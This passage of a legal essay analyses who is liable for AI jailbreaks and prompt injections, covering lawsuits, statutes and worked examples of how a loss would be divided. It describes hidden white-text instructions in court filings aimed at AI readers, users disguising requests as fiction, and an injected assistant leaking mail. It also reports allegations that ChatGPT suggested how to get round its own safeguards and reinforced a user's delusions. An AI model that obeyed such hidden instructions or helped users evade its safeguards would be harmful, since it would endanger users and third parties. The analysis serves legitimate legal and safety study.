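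OpenEvidence sued Doximity and Veracity Health that June. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Doximity's engineers allegedly posed as doctors, and that the claims included trade secret theft and CFAA violations. Bush and Gray say OpenEvidence later dropped the trade secret claim and refocused the case on unauthorised access and unfair competition.

None of the suits reached a final judgment:

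- **Pathway:** OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity bought the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).
- **Veracity Health:** The companies told the court at the end of that month that they had settled, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports.
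- **Doximity:** Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reports a settlement in October 2026.

Someone who doesn't violate the CFAA could still be liable under trade secret law, which prohibits obtaining secrets by "improper means" even if no other law forbids the method. In 1970, an appeal court applied this rule to people who had photographed a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane without trespassing. Bush and Gray think most of the existing cases favour treating a deceptive prompt as improper means too. They may be right about the method, but the information also has to be secret. A system prompt isn't a trade secret if the company publishes it, as Anthropic does, or does little to protect it.

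### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people over a scheme that used stolen credentials and bypassed AI safeguards. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft discovered in July that someone was using its customers' API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI service, to generate illicit content. The group had collected the keys from public websites.

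Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as developers of the tools. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. In its amended complaint of February 2025, Microsoft (2025) alleges that the defendants used the keys and custom software to break into the computers that run its Azure OpenAI Service. The company's claims include racketeering and interference with its property, and it asked the court for an order to stop the scheme. It isn't clear how the case has developed since.

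The stolen keys make this a strong case under the CFAA, because the defendants had no right to use the service at all, even to ask a harmless question. So a win for Microsoft wouldn't establish that bypassing safeguards is illegal for a paying customer.

### Hidden instructions to a court

Two court rulings in 2026 punished people for indirect injections without having to decide who accessed what. In May, a Brazilian labour court ruled against two lawyers who had used white text on a white background in a petition to tell any AI system to contest the petition only superficially. Bush and Gray report that the court's AI tool detected and blocked the text, but the court still fined the lawyers 84,000 reais (about $16,500) because they broke their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted it.

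*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes what appears to be the first such ruling in the US. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, filed motions in Connecticut with hidden text telling any AI that read them to agree. The judge noticed odd white space while reading the filings on paper, and in August sanctioned him under the court's rules on good faith.

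These rulings don't help the victim in case C, because strangers who send email owe no such duty. But they suggest that a court can quite easily recognise a hidden prompt as misconduct when the rule concerns honesty rather than access.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits case C better than the CFAA does. A person commits an offence under the Act by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to get unauthorised access to data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The stranger doesn't have to enter the mailbox personally, and there is no minimum loss.

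The High Court held in 2006 that the owner of a mail system consents to ordinary email, but not to email sent to disrupt the system. The case was about a teenager who had sent a former employer millions of messages, and the court considered an argument similar to one the stranger might make, that anyone with an email address agrees to receive email. By the court's reasoning, few people consent to a message designed to copy their mailbox.

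British law is also clearer about case B. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a machine, so a customer who dishonestly poses as a manager to get a refund could commit fraud even if no human reads the chat.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right" by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. A model's safety filter might count as a security measure, but the user in case A still has a right to use the chatbot. National laws can go further than the directive.

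### Researchers who test in good faith

The CFAA has no exemption for research, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes. Good intentions aren't a defence, because "intentionally" only means the person meant to gain access. The paper cites legal advice that researchers are safe if everything they access is public or open to credentials issued to them, but it calls the Act's application to attacks on AI a significant open question.

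In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability and take care to avoid harm. Albert and colleagues warn that the department could change this policy at any time. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

Many jailbreak researchers lack clear protection because of the word "security" in the policy. Making an assistant leak mail from a test account is plainly investigating a security flaw, but testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison may not be, since such a jailbreak normally doesn't count as a vulnerability. Studying whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice fits the policy's wording even less.

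This gap matters less for criminal charges than it may seem, because a jailbreak that isn't a breach of security probably isn't unauthorised access either. But a company can take whichever position suits it. OpenAI, for example, doesn't give jailbreaks CVE numbers, yet it accused the New York Times of hacking.

Copyright law has a similar gap. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, including one for good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban on circumvention.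 That may be true of account suspensions, but the refusal leaves researchers without that exemption if a company makes a copyright claim.

In March 2024, 23 AI experts proposed a safe harbour in which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith. More than 350 other people signed a letter calling for similar protection. The promise about accounts may be the more useful one, because a ban can end a project without a lawsuit. After the Power Ventures ruling, a researcher who keeps testing despite a ban may also be committing an offence, even though the original tests probably weren't one.

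OpenAI and Anthropic now promise not to sue people who find flaws and follow their disclosure rules, but these promises do little to protect most jailbreak researchers, whose work falls outside the companies' public bounty programs. Anthropic has a separate address for reporting jailbreaks, but that is not a promise of legal protection.

Any such promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher who tests case C may be using one company's email service, another's assistant and a third's model, and would need permission from all three to be safe from a lawsuit.

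## Who is liable to the people harmed?

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection often shows who behaved badly, but it's a poor guide to who has to pay for the harm. People often say that the user should answer for a jailbreak because it is the user's own act, and that the company that made the product should answer for an injection because it exploits a flaw in the product.

The arguments about jailbreaks and injections each depend on an assumption that most legal systems reject. The first holds only if nobody but the person who acted deliberately has to pay, and the second holds only if a company has to pay whenever somebody exploits a flaw in its product.

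Injured people who have no contract with a company usually sue it for negligence or under product liability law. In negligence, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. In product liability, they must show that a defect in a product caused the harm. Most American states recognise strict product liability, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), so a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.

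### When the user acted on purpose

Several people can be legally responsible for the same harm. If a landlord ignores a broken front-door lock after a series of burglaries and a burglar then attacks a tenant, the tenant may be able to sue both. Someone else's crime often breaks the legal link between a company's carelessness and the harm, but it normally doesn't if that crime was the very risk the company should have guarded against. Developers train models to refuse requests for poison recipes because some users might act on them, so a developer can't easily argue that a poisoning after a jailbreak was an unrelated event.

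It is harder to show that the developer owed the victim a duty. American courts generally expect people to avoid physically injuring others through their own conduct, but not to protect strangers from a third person. A court could treat a chatbot's answer to a jailbroken request as the developer's own dangerous conduct or as a failure to restrain a user.

A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI told a federal court it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A jailbreak would strengthen this kind of argument, because a user who disguises a request also hides the plan from the developer. It would help less if the developer's monitoring had flagged the conversation.

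The victim must also show that the chatbot made a difference. If a poisoner could easily have found the same recipe in a library, the developer can argue that the poisoning would have happened anyway. Anthropic's capability gain criterion for judging a jailbreak's severity is much the same test.

Product liability law also considers foreseeable misuse, so the maker of a chair must expect people to stand on it. Developers pay testers to jailbreak their chatbots, so they know that users try it too. But a court could decide that a chatbot doesn't have to resist every jailbreak by a determined adult, just as a kitchen knife isn't defective merely because someone can stab a person with it.

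### When somebody exploits a flaw

An exploitable flaw isn't always a defect in the legal sense. In many American states, someone claiming a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If David C is right that language models are inherently confusable, nobody can propose an alternative model without the flaw. But the victim in case C, whose assistant forwarded private messages to a stranger, can criticise the assistant's design. An assistant that asked for approval before sending mail to an unfamiliar address could have prevented the leak even if the model obeyed the stranger. The application builder controls that part of the design, so the builder is usually a better target for a lawsuit than the model developer.

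Negligence involves a similar comparison. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed it as an inequality, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an approval step would cost the builder $50,000 a year in work and lost customers, and would remove a 5% yearly chance of an attack that costs users $2 million. P × L is $100,000, so leaving out the step would be careless. If the step annoyed customers so much that it cost $300,000 a year, leaving it out wouldn't be careless on this test. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but they do weigh the same things.

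American courts often reject negligence claims for financial losses when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. A user who loses money in case C may therefore need to rely on a contract, a consumer law or a data protection law, even if the builder was plainly careless.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the EU's new rules on defective products, which apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Products marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules, but a software update that substantially modifies one can bring it under the new rules. Replacing an older chatbot's model could have this effect if it changed the chatbot's performance in ways the original risk assessment didn't foresee and increased the risk.

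Software, including AI systems, is a product under the Directive even if it runs only on the company's servers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If a builder puts an exempt AI model into a commercial product, victims can sue the builder over defects in the model but can't sue the volunteers who made it.

Case A raises a difficulty because information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the advice and left grated horseradish on her skin for hours. A developer could argue that a poison recipe is also just information.

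The victim could answer that the defect is in the software, which should have refused the request. The European Union explains in the preamble that people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. That makes the victim's argument quite strong, but courts will have to decide how to distinguish the software from the information.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the law requires or as the public at large is entitled to expect. A company therefore can't avoid liability just by listing every danger in its documentation. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children. A teenager who tells a chatbot that a dangerous question is for a story fits these examples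 better than an adult who spends days extracting a poison recipe.

A cybersecurity vulnerability can also make a product defective. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They can't do this if the defect comes from software under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The builder of the assistant in case C therefore couldn't argue that the assistant was safe at launch if the builder later left open a known route for leaking data. The Directive doesn't require updates, but it makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defect that an update would have fixed.

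The rule on third parties conflicts most directly with the rule of thumb about jailbreaks. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. The preamble's example is an attacker who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the rule covers other third parties too. When a user jailbreaks a chatbot and poisons a neighbour, the user is a third party in the neighbour's claim. If the chatbot was defective, the developer can't reduce what it owes by blaming the jailbreak.

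A court can reduce an injured person's compensation because of their own fault, for example if they negligently failed to install a security update. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot and is hurt by its answer could therefore lose some or all of their compensation. A reduction for jailbreaking depends on whether the victim is the person who did it.

If a defective model makes the assistant built on it defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the assistant's builder. The company that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the assistant's design or the builder's instructions. It could use this defence in case C if the builder let the model send mail without supervision. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

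The Directive also helps victims who can't see a company's logs. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that one is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

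The Directive covers only some losses, though, and leaves out the main loss in case C.

| Loss | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | A jailbreaking user poisons a neighbour | Yes |
| Damage to property, except property used only for work | An injected home assistant turns off the heating and the pipes burst | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data, except data used for work | Hidden text makes an assistant delete family photos | Yes |
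| Leaked data or loss of privacy | An assistant forwards private mail | No |
| Purely financial loss | A customer gets an undeserved refund | No |

Only people can claim, so a shop couldn't use the Directive even if its support bot damaged the shop's property.

Victims of a leak can seek compensation under the GDPR instead. In December 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that fear of what criminals might do with leaked data can count as damage. An organisation isn't excused merely because outsiders caused the breach, but it can escape liability by proving that it wasn't in any way responsible. The court also held that a breach doesn't by itself prove the security was inadequate. A GDPR claim may suit case C well, because the argument would be about the precautions around the assistant, not whether the model could be confused.

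### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known American lawsuit in which a company has blamed a user for getting around its safeguards. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death.

The family of a teen who died by suicide sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The article also reports an allegation that OpenAI blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help the family show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

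In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that Raine had violated its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint had quoted selectively from his chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

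The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested the way around its safeguards by telling him it could discuss suicide for writing or world-building. The family later also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards in the months before he died. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* describes the alleged change as a shift from refusing conversations about suicide to trying to comfort and engage the user.

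If Raine got round OpenAI's safeguards, as the company argues, that could show that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, that he was partly at fault, or that he broke a contract. The contract point is the weakest, because a ban in the terms of use doesn't make a product safe, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will pretend a question is for a story. That pretence is more relevant to what OpenAI could have detected. But if ChatGPT suggested it to Raine, the bypass is better evidence of a defect in the product than of his fault.

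The 100 referrals could help either side, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to help, but also that it kept detecting a danger and continued the conversation.

The case is still at an early stage, with no trial date or ruling on liability reported as of early December. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) joined the case with 11 other lawsuits in February, with OpenAI's support and over the Raine family's opposition, and paused them all until another judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

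*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expect them to join this proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety. As evidence against the company, they point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. In *Raine*, OpenAI instead uses a bypass as evidence against the user.

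The joined cases may also test whether ChatGPT is legally a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most claims to proceed in a similar case against Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. The judge treated its app as a product insofar as the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a final ruling on the question.

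### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also be liable for what its chatbot says when nobody has attacked the chatbot. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page on the airline's website, customers couldn't claim the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

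In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, a customer misled by its chatbot, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

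The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive, and California now has a similar rule. Since January 2026, defendants there can't use the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still blame an attacker or the victim.

Moffatt won because he asked an honest question and reasonably relied on the answer. The visitor who told the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with everything could not claim to have reasonably relied on its offer of a one-dollar car. In case B, a customer who posed as a manager would have a similar problem if the shop asked for the refund back. If the customer only asked, and the bot said an exception was possible, the customer's position would be closer to Moffatt's.

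### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. It would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

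The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That rule fits case C better than case A, because forwarding the mail is an action and the people whose messages leaked are third parties. In case A, the poison recipe is text, and the user who jailbroke the chatbot intended to get it. The draft could make the distinction between jailbreaks and injections matter more than it does in existing liability law, depending on how Congress defined "unintended" and "action".

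It might also assign the model developer more responsibility than case C justifies, since the application builder is usually better able to prevent the loss.

### Dividing the loss in case C

Suppose the stranger uses the messages from case C to take $100,000 from the user's savings, the bank won't refund it, and nobody can find the stranger. The user sues the builder and the developer in an American state that allows such a claim. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the stranger, 30% to the builder, 10% to the developer and none to the user.

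In some states, each defendant pays only its own share. The builder owes $30,000 and the developer $10,000, so if the attacker disappears, the user bears the remaining $60,000 despite having done nothing wrong. In other states, including California for financial losses like this one, the two companies are jointly liable and the user can collect the whole $100,000 from either. If the companies then split the attacker's share in proportion to their own, the builder pays $75,000 and the developer $25,000.

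The table changes one fact at a time. The percentages are only illustrations, since juries could reasonably choose others.

| Fact changed | Fault: attacker / builder / developer / user | User's unpaid loss if each company pays its own share | User's unpaid loss if the companies are jointly liable | Final cost to builder / developer if jointly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 / 30 / 10 / 0 | $60,000 | $0 | $75,000 / $25,000 |
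| The user turned off an approval step despite a clear warning | 50 / 20 / 10 / 20 | $70,000 | $20,000 | $53,333 / $26,667 |
| The builder ignored a report of the flaw for six months | 40 / 50 / 10 / 0 | $40,000 | $0 | $83,333 / $16,667 |
| The developer hid tests showing that a new model was easier to inject | 50 / 20 / 30 / 0 | $50,000 | $0 | $40,000 / $60,000 |
| The builder is bankrupt | 60 / 30 / 10 / 0 | $90,000 | $0 | $0 / $100,000 |
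| Both companies took reasonable care | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 / $0 |

Some states compromise by spreading a missing person's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. If the user turned off the approval step, the attacker's $50,000 would be split 2:1:2 among the builder, developer and user. In total, the builder would bear $40,000 of the loss, the developer $20,000 and the user $40,000.

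The last row is a serious problem for the rule of thumb. The attack is still a prompt injection and exploits a weakness in the model, but the user recovers nothing in negligence because neither company was careless. Strict product liability could change that result if a court accepted that the assistant was a defective product and that the law covered the loss.

The final costs in the table also apply only if the companies' contract does not change the split between them. Model developers usually require indemnities, which might make the builder repay the developer's share.

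In the EU, the Directive wouldn't cover the stolen savings. If the hidden text had made the assistant destroy the user's family photos instead, the Directive could apply, and the attacker's disappearance wouldn't reduce what the companies owed.

### Dividing the loss in cases A and B

In a more harmful version of case A, a user jailbreaks a chatbot and uses its instructions to poison a neighbour, who survives. The neighbour's medical costs and lost income come to $400,000, and a jury awards another $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury finds the user, who has no money, 90% at fault and the developer 10%.

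If the developer pays only its own 10% share, it owes the neighbour $100,000. California makes negligent defendants jointly liable for financial losses but not for pain and suffering, so the developer would owe all $400,000 of the financial losses plus 10% of the $600,000 for pain and suffering, or $460,000. Under the EU Directive, the developer of a defective chatbot could owe the full $1 million, less any pain and suffering that national law doesn't compensate. Under the rule of thumb, the developer would owe the neighbour nothing in any of these places.

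These figures assume the neighbour has shown that the developer owed a duty, that it was careless or its chatbot was defective, and that this contributed to the harm. If the same recipe was in a library book, the developer might owe nothing. If the user had been hurt instead, a user found 90% at fault would recover at most $100,000 in California, and many other states would award nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame.

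Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) notes that the cases joined in the California proceeding include a murder-suicide, in which one victim was not the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself. Because the estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed with him too readily, a ruling might not settle who is liable when a user gets around a refusal. But it could help decide whether a developer owes any duty to people its users hurt.

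Case B is simpler because the shop usually suffers the loss. If the customer lied to get a $200 late refund, the shop can try to recover the $200. If the customer only pleaded, the shop probably bears the loss, since it gave the bot the power to grant refunds. The model developer would normally owe nothing.

If the bot also revealed another customer's address while granting the refund, that customer might have a data protection claim against the shop. The shop couldn't defend itself by arguing that a user extracted the address rather than a stranger sending an email.

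### If a company admits that some attacks will succeed

Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged limits to their defences. Such statements help a company rebut the claim that it should have built a perfect model, since negligence law requires only reasonable care. Vassilev's proof supports the same argument.

A company that has honestly and publicly explained a danger is also harder to accuse of deception, which matters because the state attorneys general are suing OpenAI mainly over its claims of safety. If the public knows that people can jailbreak any chatbot, the developer can also argue that nobody is entitled to expect one that never fails.

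But an admission makes it very difficult to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. In Hand's inequality, a company that expects injections to succeed can't treat the probability of harm (P) as close to zero, so it is harder to justify leaving out cheap precautions outside the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested, so a builder who has since relied on a filter alone would also struggle to call that reasonable care.

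Admitting to a known defect also defeats one defence in the EU Directive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence doesn't cover a known defect, even if nobody can cure it.

A court may find that a user who was warned accepted some of the risk by turning off an approval step, but the user's friends, whose messages also leaked, never saw the warning. Under the Directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe for anyone.

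The admission therefore helps a model developer most in case A, where the victim may have no better design to propose than a model that refuses more often. It hurts the builder most in case C, because a builder can limit what the assistant sends without solving prompt injection. If the builder knew that some injections would succeed and still let the assistant email any address without approval, its own warning would be evidence that it had been careless.
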